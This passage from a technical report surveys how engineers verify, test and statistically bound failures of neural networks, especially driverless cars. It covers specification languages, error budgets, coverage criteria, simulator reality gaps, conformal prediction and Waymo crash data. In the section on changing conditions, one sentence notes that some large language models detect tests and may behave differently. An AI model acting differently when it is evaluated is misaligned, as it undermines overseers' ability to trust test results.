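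The translation can also differ slightly from the rule. In the ACAS Xu example, the loss is zero when b and c are equal, but the system might then still advise "clear of conflict". *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have found such differences between what training optimises and what the verifier checks even for robustness. One definition of robustness requires the label to stay the same, and another requires the scores to move by no more than a small amount δ. If the scores for two labels go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the network meets the first definition but fails the second for any δ below 0.3.

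Certified training replaces the search with a sound bound over all of X. If the bound satisfies the rule, it proves that the network satisfies the rule everywhere in X. This proof covers every input the rule applies to when the rule is about a fixed range of speeds and distances, but when the rule is about images, it covers only the boxes around the training images, so developers still have to verify the network on new images.

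### One specification for training, proof and use

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that developers should write each rule once, in a language that a compiler can translate for every later step. At present, a machine learning engineer typically writes the rule as a loss function in Python, and a verification engineer writes it again as a query for a verifier. The requirements for the surrounding system may contain a third version, and nothing guarantees that the versions agree.

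Vehicle is a specification language whose compiler can turn a rule into a loss for training, queries for a verifier and a statement for the proof assistant Agda, where engineers can use the verified rule in a proof about the whole program. Vehicle also checks sizes, so it rejects a rule for images of 28 by 28 pixels when applied to a network with a different input size. A robustness rule that takes one line of mathematics fills a couple of thousand lines in the older query language VNN-LIB, but only about a page in Vehicle. CAISAR, a French platform with a similar aim, supports more verifiers and can combine them, but its type system cannot express array sizes.

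The link to the whole program matters because a network rarely receives quantities in the units engineers use. Suppose a car must brake when the distance to the vehicle ahead is below 40 m, and the software divides that distance by 100 before passing it to the network. The verifier proves that the network brakes for every input below 0.4. If a later version of the software divides by 50 instead, a distance of 30 m becomes 0.6, which is outside the proved range. The proof about the network is still correct, but the car might not brake. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch between the quantities in the problem and the numbers the network uses the embedding gap. A specification written in metres that includes the conversion closes this gap, provided the deployed software uses the same conversion.

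Because Vehicle provides a shared language, engineers know that a proof from the verifier concerns the same rule they trained for and rely on elsewhere. The language cannot correct a rule that omits ghost braking, and the loss that its compiler produces is still subject to the search failures described above.

### From data to deployed code

The SMIRK team requires its data to include pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 m. A program can check this exactly by counting the images in each distance band. It can also check that every pixel value is in range and every label is an allowed one. These checks guarantee that the data have the required form and quantity, but they cannot show that the labels are correct or that the images resemble what the camera will record.

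There is usually no formula for the images that a network will receive in use, so specifications instead cover small regions around the images in a dataset. Vehicle and CAISAR can apply a rule to each image in a dataset file. The resulting proof does not cover kinds of images that are missing from the dataset.

The property goes to the verifier in VNN-LIB, which has been the competition's standard language since 2021. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that version 1.0 needed replacing because it lacked a formal grammar, a way to state which number format a proof should assume, and an exact definition of what a query meant. Without a formal grammar, different tools accepted slightly different files. Version 2.0 supplies all three, and the team checked in Agda that the definitions are consistent. An engineer who wants a proof over real numbers must now write the type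 "real", which explicitly permits the verifier to ignore rounding.

A version 2.0 file can also refer to several networks. To prove monotonicity, engineers used to join two copies of a network into one larger file, so they verified a different file from the one they deployed. They can now declare the second copy equal to the first. In the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the regular track came with a version 2.0 file, although Ladner and colleagues report that tools fell back on version 1.0 for constructs they did not support.

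The meaning of a VNN-LIB query still depends on the meaning of the network file, which is usually in ONNX, a common exchange format. An ONNX file describes a network as a graph of operators such as addition and convolution, but ONNX has no formal definition of what its operators compute. In 2024, Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation defined convolution only as an operator that "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) adds that ONNX does not specify what happens when a result is too large for its number format. For example, the largest signed 8-bit integer is 127, and ONNX does not define the result of 127 + 1 in that format.

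A working group called SONNX, whose members include Airbus, Thales and the French research centres ONERA and CEA, has been developing a safe profile of ONNX since 2024. The profile would define a subset of ONNX's operators exactly. Roy and colleagues report that the group has not announced a release date. Some of its members have published a first piece of the work, *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. For each operator it covers, the paper gives a mathematical definition and a concrete implementation, proves that the implementation matches the definition, and extracts C code from the implementation. It covers only a selection of operators, while ONNX had 193 in 2025, according to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025). Engineers can also test faster implementations against the verified code, according to *Dependable AI*, an announcement by Critical Software, a company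 in the group. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) calls the profile promising but says its practical value depends on qualified tools for importing, exporting and generating code.

The next step turns the ONNX file into code for the target computer. Engineers can require this code to produce exactly the same output bits as the training software, but that takes a lot of effort. Valot and colleagues, from Airbus Helicopters and ONERA, use an error budget instead. One of their two networks estimates a helicopter's weight. Its average error on 4,288 test samples is 0.053, and the limit is 0.07. If the deployed code's output never differs from the trained network's by more than 0.017, its average error cannot exceed the limit. They repeated this calculation for eight measures of error, and the strictest allowed a difference of at most 0.008.

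On an embedded processor, the 32-bit C code differed by at most 0.0000007 on the test samples, less than one ten-thousandth of the budget. Versions with 16-bit integers also passed, but 12-bit versions of both networks failed. The team checked the difference only on samples and did not prove it for all inputs. They also had to rebuild the weight estimator by hand in a modelling tool for avionics, because the open-source code generators could not handle one of its operators.

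A robustness proof can also cover the deployed code if it includes an error budget. If each score in the code differs from the verified network's score by at most ε, the gap between any two scores differs by at most 2ε. So if the verifier proves that one label's score exceeds every other score by more than 2ε throughout the input box, the code assigns that label too. The bound ε must hold for every input in the box, and testing samples cannot establish this.

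A more direct approach is to verify the generated code itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) translates competition benchmarks into C for this purpose. After translation, a "proved" verdict on the ONNX file does not count as one on the C program. Counterexamples are easier to carry over because anyone can run the C program on them. *TorchLean* (2026) tries to reduce the number of translation steps by starting with networks defined in the proof assistant Lean, although it still needs an unverified Python step to import ONNX files.

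### After retraining or compression

A network needs a new proof each time it is retrained or compressed, but engineers can sometimes reuse the old proof by bounding how far the new network's scores can be from the old ones. As with deployed code, the label stays the same if the old proof showed that the top score exceeded every other score by more than twice that bound.

This works much better if the verifier analyses both networks together. Urban's toy program, for example, contains the line −0.31x₁ + 0.99x₂ − 0.63. Suppose that compression rounds the first two numbers to −0.3 and 1, and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. If the verifier analyses the two versions separately, it finds that each ranges from −1.93 to 0.67 and can conclude only that they differ by at most 2.6. Subtracting the original line from the compressed one leaves 0.01x₁ + 0.01x₂, so they actually differ by at most 0.02.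 For this case, VNN-LIB 2.0 lets users declare that two networks have the same structure but may have different weights, so that a verifier can share its results between them. The 2026 competition had a benchmark of 50 such instances based on ACAS Xu.

Comparing the new network with the old one suits compression, which is supposed to preserve the network's behaviour, but retraining is usually meant to change it. If a team retrains a detector because it misses pedestrians at dusk, the new network should disagree with the old one on those images, so the old proofs are of no use there. The team has to verify the original property again on the new weights, and the verifier may not finish. For the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, the checks that timed out in the first verification took about 400 hours of computing.

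## Testing, simulation and statistical bounds on failure

Engineers can estimate how often a component fails by running it many times and counting the failures. The count is informative only if the tests resemble real use and someone can tell when the component has failed.

### Coverage criteria

Testers of conventional software measure coverage, the share of a program's structure that their tests exercise, to find where tests are missing. Statement coverage counts the lines that have run. Under modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which aviation requires for its most critical software, testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For "brake if the object is close and the car is moving", they need one test where both conditions are true, one where only the first is true, and one where only the second is true.

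A neural network has almost no decisions of this kind. One image runs nearly every line of its code, so ordinary code coverage is close to 100% after a single test. *DeepXplore* (Pei et al., 2017) therefore introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. If four of a network's six neurons exceed 0 and one exceeds 0.75, coverage is 67% at a threshold of 0 and 17% at a threshold of 0.75. A full set of 10,000 digit images covered between 58% and 84% of the neurons in the three digit networks tested in the paper.

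Many variants followed. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes several, including an adaptation of MC/DC and a criterion that divides each neuron's range into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Surprise coverage instead compares the neurons' responses to a test input with their responses to the training data.

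A more recent criterion, NLC, measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that adding tests can lower it. If two tests produce outputs of 10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests that produce 5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, although the larger set tests everything the smaller one did. NLC's developers avoid this by ignoring tests that lower the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, reordering the tests lowered NLC by up to 10.42%.

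### Whether neuron coverage predicts faults

Neuron coverage would be a useful target if test sets with higher coverage exposed more faults. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) checked this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* using 2,095 test sets for eight networks. They created the test images with standard adversarial attacks, modified to increase coverage. Only two of their 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and successful attacks, while 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural.

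That experiment counted a successful attack as a fault, so it does not show whether coverage helps find mistakes on ordinary images. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) grouped misclassified test images into clusters and treated each cluster as one fault. To check whether the clusters represented different faults, the team retrained a network on most of the images in one cluster. On average, the retrained network correctly classified 67% of that cluster's remaining images but only 28% of the images in other clusters, which suggests that errors in different clusters mostly have different causes.

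The team then drew random test sets of five sizes and counted the faults each exposed. For four combinations of network and dataset, a measure of how much the images in a set differ from one another had a rank correlation of 0.25 to 0.39 with the number of faults at every size. Neuron coverage had a significant positive correlation with the number of faults in only two of the 20 cases. The measure of image differences is still a weak guide, but it can be computed without access to the tested network's neurons.

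*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reviews 19 empirical studies and finds mostly weak links between coverage and errors, although surprise coverage did better than neuron coverage in several of them. For language models, *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that inputs causing errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise. The coverage criteria did respond to diversity, correctly ranking test sets by the variety of their inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and of their categories in 30.

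Low neuron coverage can be a sign that tests are too similar, but high coverage is poor evidence that they are sufficient. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) suggests that a test set may reach high coverage because it shares the training set's biases. If the training images contain no wheelchair users, the network may have no neuron that responds to wheelchairs, so the tests can cover every neuron without including a wheelchair user.

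### Finding failures on purpose

A tester who generates thousands of new images rarely has a correct answer for each. Metamorphic testing instead checks whether the outputs for related images have the expected relation to each other. For example, if the tester mirrors an image, a pedestrian detector should find the same pedestrian at the mirrored position, and if the tester adds a little fog, the detector should still find the pedestrian. A violation reveals an error without anyone labelling the new image, but the test passes if the detector misses the pedestrian in both images.

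The relation must also be valid. If dense fog completely hides a pedestrian, a changed answer is correct. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* describes a study in which automatic generators meant to preserve an image's true label often changed it. Differential testing doesn't require a relation. It runs several networks on the same input and checks whether they disagree, so it cannot reveal errors that they all share.

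To test a whole vehicle, engineers usually describe scenarios, such as a pedestrian crossing from behind a parked van, and vary the details in a simulator. Search-based testing uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next one. If the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian is 4 m at a walking speed of 1.0 m/s and 2.5 m at 1.5 m/s, the next run uses a faster pedestrian. The search continues until the gap reaches zero or the budget runs out. Engineers call this falsification when the aim is to violate a precise specification.

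A search can return many versions of the same failure. *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* argues, from theory and from experiments on a parking system and a digit classifier, that searches do not adequately cover the inputs that cause failures when they optimize for several goals at once, such as a small gap and a high speed. To help diagnose failures, *Fail2Drive* (2026) pairs each unfamiliar driving scenario with a familiar one at the same place and with the same traffic, so a difference in performance must come from the one thing that changed.

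Fault injection tests how a system copes when a part goes wrong. For example, Piazzoni and colleagues fed artificial perception errors to Apollo. Engineers can also flip single bits in a network's stored weights, as a hardware fault might. In a 32-bit weight of 0.5, flipping the last bit changes the value by 0.00000006, while flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to about 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup>. To estimate a crash rate from the share of injected faults that cause a crash, engineers also need to know how often such faults occur.

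If a search for collisions finds them in 40 of 100 tested scenarios, that does not mean the car would crash in 40% of real encounters, because the search favors scenarios likely to end in a collision. To estimate the real rate, testers must sample scenarios as often as they occur in use, or correct for the difference. For example, if they simulate a dangerous crossing 100 times as often as it occurs, they should count each failure there as one hundredth of a failure.

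### Do simulated failures happen on the road?

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that a simulator gives false confidence when it is more forgiving than reality and raises false alarms when it is harsher. Only 61 of the 235 studies they reviewed measured more than one of sensor realism, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Most of the studies therefore cannot show whether more realistic images make test results more accurate.

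Safety results can depend on the simulator. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) took critical pedestrian scenarios from one industry-grade simulator, reran them in another, and found that the safety result often changed.

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes simulated tests that were repeated on a track with a real car. The simulator was useful for choosing track tests but was a poor substitute for them. Two tests that had failed in simulation were run eight times in total on the track, and five of those runs were unsafe, including one with a collision. No violation occurred in the tests rated safe in simulation, but one occurred in a test rated marginally safe. Distances also differed from those in simulation. In the first run of one marginal test, the car came within 1.94 m of the pedestrian, compared with 5.85 m in the simulator. In another, the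 smallest distance ranged from 3 to 14 m between runs.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared four ways of testing a small indoor car. The first was fully real and the second fully simulated. In the third, the real car drove on simulated sensor data. In the fourth, called mixed reality, it used its real sensors with virtual objects added to the data. The table gives the number of runs that ended in a collision or with the car off the track.

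| Driving system and course | Real | Simulated | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, difficult course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar system, difficult course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

The simulator raised false alarms in the first row and gave false confidence in the other two. With so few runs, the difference between four failures in eight runs and none in eight could be due to chance, but the difference between none in five and five in five probably is not. On an easier course, neither system failed under any method.

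The simulated car also travelled 30% further than the real one under the same throttle commands. Yet when the team gave the lidar system the exact positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both in reality and in simulation. The failures on the difficult course therefore came from perception. Developers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) similarly say that a simulator good enough for testing planning or control may be unsuitable for testing perception.

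### What a test without failures proves

Suppose that a component fails with probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If p is large, a long run of passes would be a remarkable coincidence. Engineers can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, every p for which the chance of n passes is below 5%. The upper limit is the p that solves

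(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05.

For small p, (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> is close to e<sup>−np</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so the upper limit on p is about 3/n. After 3,000 passes and no failures, the limit is about one failure in 1,000 trials. One failure would raise it to about 4.7/n. The 95% confidence level means that the method gives too low a limit in at most 5% of cases. It is not the probability that this particular component meets the limit.

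Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed that testing is too slow to confirm that a system fails at most once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, engineers would need three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take 342 years.

Redundancy could shorten testing if the redundant versions failed independently. If two versions of the software each fail once in about 32,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Demonstrating each version's failure rate would take about 95,000 hours of testing, or 11 years. But Butler and Finelli argued that experiments cannot establish independence at such low rates. To detect a rare shared failure, engineers would have to run both versions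 together for about as long as the test they had hoped to avoid.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to road deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the required distance without a death is 3/(1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup>), or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it. Injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the same calculation gives 3.9 million miles. Crash rates from deployed fleets therefore become informative about injuries long before they do about deaths.

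Even a good fleet would probably fail this test. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would average three deaths over 275 million miles and have only a 5% chance of none. A fleet with half that death rate would have a 22% chance. To have an 80% chance of passing, a fleet would need a death rate about one-thirteenth that of human drivers.

Scenario-based testing can reduce the distance by concentrating on the encounters that matter. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) proposes estimating the probability of failure per scenario. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van once every 1,000 miles. A car would have to drive 30 million miles to meet this scenario 30,000 times, but a simulator can run all 30,000 encounters in far less time. If the car passes them all, the upper limit on its failure rate in this scenario is one in 10,000 encounters,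 or one in 10 million miles. This limit holds only if the simulated car fails as often as the real one, and the method covers only scenarios that someone has listed. The paper's models show that neither scenario-based nor mile-based testing is always better.

### Lowering the burden with prior evidence

Engineers usually have some evidence about a system before a new test begins, such as proofs about parts of it, results from earlier tests or experience with a similar product. Bayesian inference combines this prior evidence with new data, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can fully justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less prior information and makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with it.

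Let p be the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Suppose the engineers are 90% confident, before any test driving, that their car's rate is at most a tenth of that, a value called ε. The method then chooses the least favourable prior that agrees with this statement. It puts the 90% exactly at ε and the other 10% just above p, where a car that misses the target is hardest to expose. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car meets the target are

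new odds = old odds × e<sup>n(p − ε)</sup>.

The prior odds are 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. The exponential factor must therefore reach 19/9, which takes about 76 million miles instead of 275 million.

Most of the gain comes from the prior. With 50% prior confidence instead of 90%, the engineers would need 300 million miles, more than the 3/n rule requires. The two results differ in meaning, because only the Bayesian 95% is a probability that the car meets the target. If the engineers were 90% confident only that the car's rate is at most p, then ε = p and the exponential would stay at 1. More miles without a death would not raise their confidence, because the worst-case prior gives cars that meet the target and cars that miss it practically the same rate.

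A single death can also reduce the guaranteed confidence to zero, because the worst-case prior then gives every good car a death rate of exactly zero, which the death rules out. Engineers can prevent this by also justifying a lower limit on the rate. In every version of the argument, the prior must rest on evidence other than the test miles, or the same evidence counts twice.

### Randomized smoothing

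Statistics can also support a robustness guarantee for a single image. Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from any existing one. The new classifier runs the original on many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common label. The noise in each pixel value comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Let p<sub>A</sub> be the probability of the most common label under this noise and p<sub>B</sub> the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then gives the same label to every image within the distance

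R = (σ/2) × (Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>A</sub>) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>B</sub>)),

where Φ<sup>−1</sup>(q) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability q. With σ = 0.5, p<sub>A</sub> = 0.9 and p<sub>B</sub> = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

The formula works because moving the image slightly shifts the distribution of its noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new distributions mostly overlap. In the worst case, a shift by distance r lowers Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>A</sub>) by r/σ. At r = 0.64 it falls from 1.28 to 0, a probability of 50%, and the runner-up class becomes as likely as the top class.

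The radius R is a straight-line distance. In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 allows every value to change by just under three of its 256 levels. The method doesn't use the network's internals, so it can handle networks too large for a verifier. But the guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, and each decision takes many runs of the network. Strong noise also tends to make the classifier less accurate.

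Unlike a verifier's proof, the result has a small chance of being wrong, because engineers must estimate p<sub>A</sub> from samples. If all of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that p<sub>A</sub> is at least 0.997, and the radius is 1.37. If all of 100,000 copies receive the same label, the radius is 2.0, so a hundred times as much computing extends it by less than half.

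### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction attaches a margin of error to each output. The runtime monitor in the previous section needed exactly this, a limit on how far a measured distance can be from the true one. Engineers take n calibration images that they did not use in training, measure the network's error on each and sort the errors. For a guarantee of 1 − α, the margin q is the error at position

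k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 images and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 4 m, the method reports each new distance as the network's estimate plus or minus 4 m.

This works because, if the new image comes from the same source as the 99 others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error. This holds for any network, but a bad one gets a wide margin. For a classifier, the error score can be 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the true label, and the output is the set of all labels whose score is at most q. Scarbro and colleagues built the sets of possible positions for their robot in this way.

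The 90% is an average over images and over possible calibration sets. For a particular calibration set of 99 images, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. The average can also hide low coverage in one group of images. If the margin is large enough for 94% of clear-weather images but only 54% of foggy ones, and a tenth of the images are foggy, overall coverage is still 90%. Guaranteeing coverage for each individual image requires further assumptions, because the calibration data rarely contain the same image even once.

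Calculating separate margins for clear weather and fog would correct the difference between the groups if each group has enough data. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 calibration cases per group, and a 99% guarantee needs at least 99. With fewer cases, k exceeds n, and the only valid margin is infinite.

### When conditions change or trials are linked

All these guarantees depend on how the tests relate to real use. The 3/n limit applies only to the mixture of conditions in the tests, so distribution shift can invalidate it. Suppose 30 of 3,000 successful tests took place in fog. The overall limit is 0.1%, but the limit for fog alone is 9.5%. If half of all real driving were in fog, a failure rate of nearly 5% would be consistent with the data. Testing in a simulator introduces another shift. In the small-car experiment, eight simulated runs without a failure would have put the limit at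 31%, yet the real car failed in four of its eight runs. Some large language models can also detect that they are being tested, and may then behave differently even when the inputs look the same as in real use.

Counting linked trials as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A camera that records ten images a second collects 3.6 million in 100 hours. If a detector passes on all of them, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of less than one failure per million images. But if the detector either passes or fails on all the images in a ten-second scene, there are only 36,000 independent trials, and the limit is 100 times higher. SMIRK's clustered misses suggest that such links are common. The simplest fix is to count scenes or whole drives instead of images.

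Conservative Bayesian inference has the same two problems, because it uses the same formula for the chance of passing every test. Miles driven on dry roads do not support a claim about driving in snow, and 1,000 cars running the same network in the same storm are not 1,000 independent trials. After retraining, engineers can use the earlier miles as prior evidence only if they can argue that the new network is no worse than the old one.

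In randomized smoothing, engineers generate the random trials themselves, so independence is easier to secure, but it still needs checking. If a programming error made the software repeat the same ten noise patterns 100 times, the 1,000 unanimous results would count as only ten trials, and the radius they support would fall from 1.37 to 0.32. The guarantee for each certified image still holds when the weather shifts from clear to fog, but a foggy image may receive a wrong label that is stable. The share of images that were certified and correct in earlier tests may also not hold in fog.

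Conformal prediction loses its guarantee under either problem. In the example with 94% coverage in clear weather and 54% in fog, a region where half the images are foggy would have 74% coverage instead of 90%. Engineers can correct for this by giving more weight to the calibration cases that are more common in the new setting, provided they know how the frequencies have changed and the network's errors within each condition have stayed the same. Another method widens the margin after each miss and narrows it after each success. This keeps average coverage over the long run near its target even as conditions change, but it needs the true answer soon after each prediction, and it can miss several times in a row before the margin is wide enough.

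To handle linked images, engineers can treat each drive as one calibration case and use its largest error as the score. With at least 19 drives, the margin then has a 95% probability of covering every image of a new drive. This also avoids the problem in the robot experiment, where the 95% applied to each image rather than to a whole run.

### Estimates for each type of situation

A more general fix is to estimate performance separately for each type of situation and combine the estimates, weighting each by how often that situation occurs. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) tried this in *CUBICS* with a detector for people in traffic photographs. Overall, the detector found 16,101 of 24,650 people, or 65%. It also found 65% in clear daylight, but only five of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk.

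For each situation, the method starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which keeps small samples from producing extreme estimates. The estimate for fog is (5 + 1)/(22 + 2) = 25%, with a 95% range of about 10% to 44%. The detector missed the only case of a truck in fog at night, and the estimate for that situation is 33% instead of zero. When Herd and colleagues combined all situations, the overall estimate for people stayed at 65%, but their measure of its uncertainty was 21 times that of the pooled estimate.

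An engineer can use these figures to decide where to collect more data or where to forbid use of the system. If the car moves to a foggier region, the engineer can update the frequency of each situation without retesting the detector, as long as the detector performs the same within each situation.

The labels must be accurate, though. If 1% of the clear-daylight cases were wrongly recorded as fog at dawn or dusk, these errors would outnumber the 22 real cases, and the estimate for fog would double to 51%. The method can divide a case between situations when the weather is uncertain, but this does not help if the sensor reports the wrong weather with high confidence.

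The number of situations also grows quickly as features are added. Ten features with three values each, such as weather, light and road type, produce 59,049 combinations. Engineers would need about 177 million tests without a failure to show, with 95% confidence for each combination, that its failure rate is below 0.1%. They would need even more to have 95% confidence in all the limits at once. For 100 situations with n successful tests each, this raises the limit on each failure rate from 3/n to about 7.6/n. Grouping similar situations reduces the number of tests but can hide differences within a group, such as a higher failure rate for pedestrians in dark clothing at night.

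Herd and colleagues acknowledge further limits. Their method gives old and new data equal weight, so it responds slowly when performance drifts. It also treats missing a distant, half-hidden person as just as serious as missing a nearby person in full view. The estimate leaves out any situation that nobody has listed, however dangerous.

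## Evidence from systems in operation

Once a system is in service, engineers can count its failures in real conditions without having to show that a simulator matches those conditions. They still need a fair baseline for the count. Driverless taxis have the largest public record, and most of it comes from Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had logged 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crash rates on roads other than freeways with those of human drivers in the same areas. It counts crashes regardless of who caused them or who was hurt.

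| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

The first row amounts to about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. A 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction lies between 85% and 99% if the human rate is exactly right. Waymo takes crash severity from police reports and marks a case "unknown" when it cannot get the report. If three of the unknown cases were also serious, the reduction would fall to 90%.

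Any-injury crashes are common enough (about 183, against 1,024 expected) that chance matters little, and the main uncertainty is in the human benchmark. Waymo's researchers start from police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, and raise the injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the 82% reduction would be 74%. The researchers cannot adjust for the time of day, because the mileage estimates are annual averages. The method passed peer review in an earlier study, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. In that study, Waymo's rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections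 was 96% below the human benchmark, with an interval of 87% to 99%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, studied Waymo's crashes in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read the crash reports that operators must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator. Many reports describe trivial contact, so the researchers counted only crashes for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. They found 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, which is 0.32 times the human rate (interval 0.25 to 0.40). For injury crashes the ratio was 0.19 (interval 0.11 to 0.32), but this estimate rests on 14 crashes and leaves out seven of unknown severity. Counting all seven as injury crashes would raise the ratio to 0.28.

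Both studies find that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but they use very different benchmarks. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human injury-crash rate at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. The lower figure covers the whole urban area and is not corrected for unreported crashes. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is still 47% below it, even though the comparison is unfair to Waymo, which must report injuries that a human driver might not. The evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage.

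Empty cars account for part of the difference, because nobody inside them can be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the crashes of all US operators of automated driving systems with a national sample of crashes by human drivers. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes, 44% of those where the driverless car had an occupant, and 66% of the human crashes. Empty cars explain about 42% of the gap in severity. As a rough correction, scaling the institute's injury ratio by 44/28 would raise it from 0.19 to 0.30. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off airbags have fallen by as much as injury crashes.

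In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's centre for transport technology, also objects that Waymo had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. The institute's data support the concern: 48% of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of the human crashes, even after freeway crashes were excluded. Other researchers want to know how often remote staff help the cars. With such help, the comparison would still describe the service as it runs, but it would credit the software with some of the staff's work.

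None of this evidence extends to other companies. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), only Waymo publishes the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Operators also write the crash descriptions, and their wording can mislead. Recorded damage showed that the automated car had struck the other party in 26 crashes, but a language model given only the descriptions classified the automated car as the striking party in only seven of them.

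### What the mileage says about deaths

Zipper reports two fatal crashes involving Waymo cars in about 127 million miles, neither of them directly Waymo's responsibility. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that this is a worse rate than the American average of one death per 80 million miles. But the national rate counts deaths, while the Waymo rate counts fatal crashes involving a Waymo car. If three cars collide and one person dies, the one death is divided by the miles of all three cars in the national rate. If one of those cars is a Waymo, the crash is divided by Waymo's miles alone in the Waymo rate.

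Data from Teoh and colleagues allow a closer comparison. In the areas they studied, human-driven vehicles were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million. At that rate, human-driven vehicles would be involved in 2.8 fatal crashes over 127 million miles, compared with Waymo's two. A count of two is compatible with a true average between 0.2 and 7.2, so Waymo's rate could be anywhere from less than a tenth of the human rate to two and a half times as high. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths alone. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that a clear comparison will require about two billion miles.

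### Three failures and what could have caught them

Crash rates show how often a system fails, but engineers have to examine individual failures to learn whether the system misperceived the scene, lacked a requirement for it, or perceived it correctly and responded badly.

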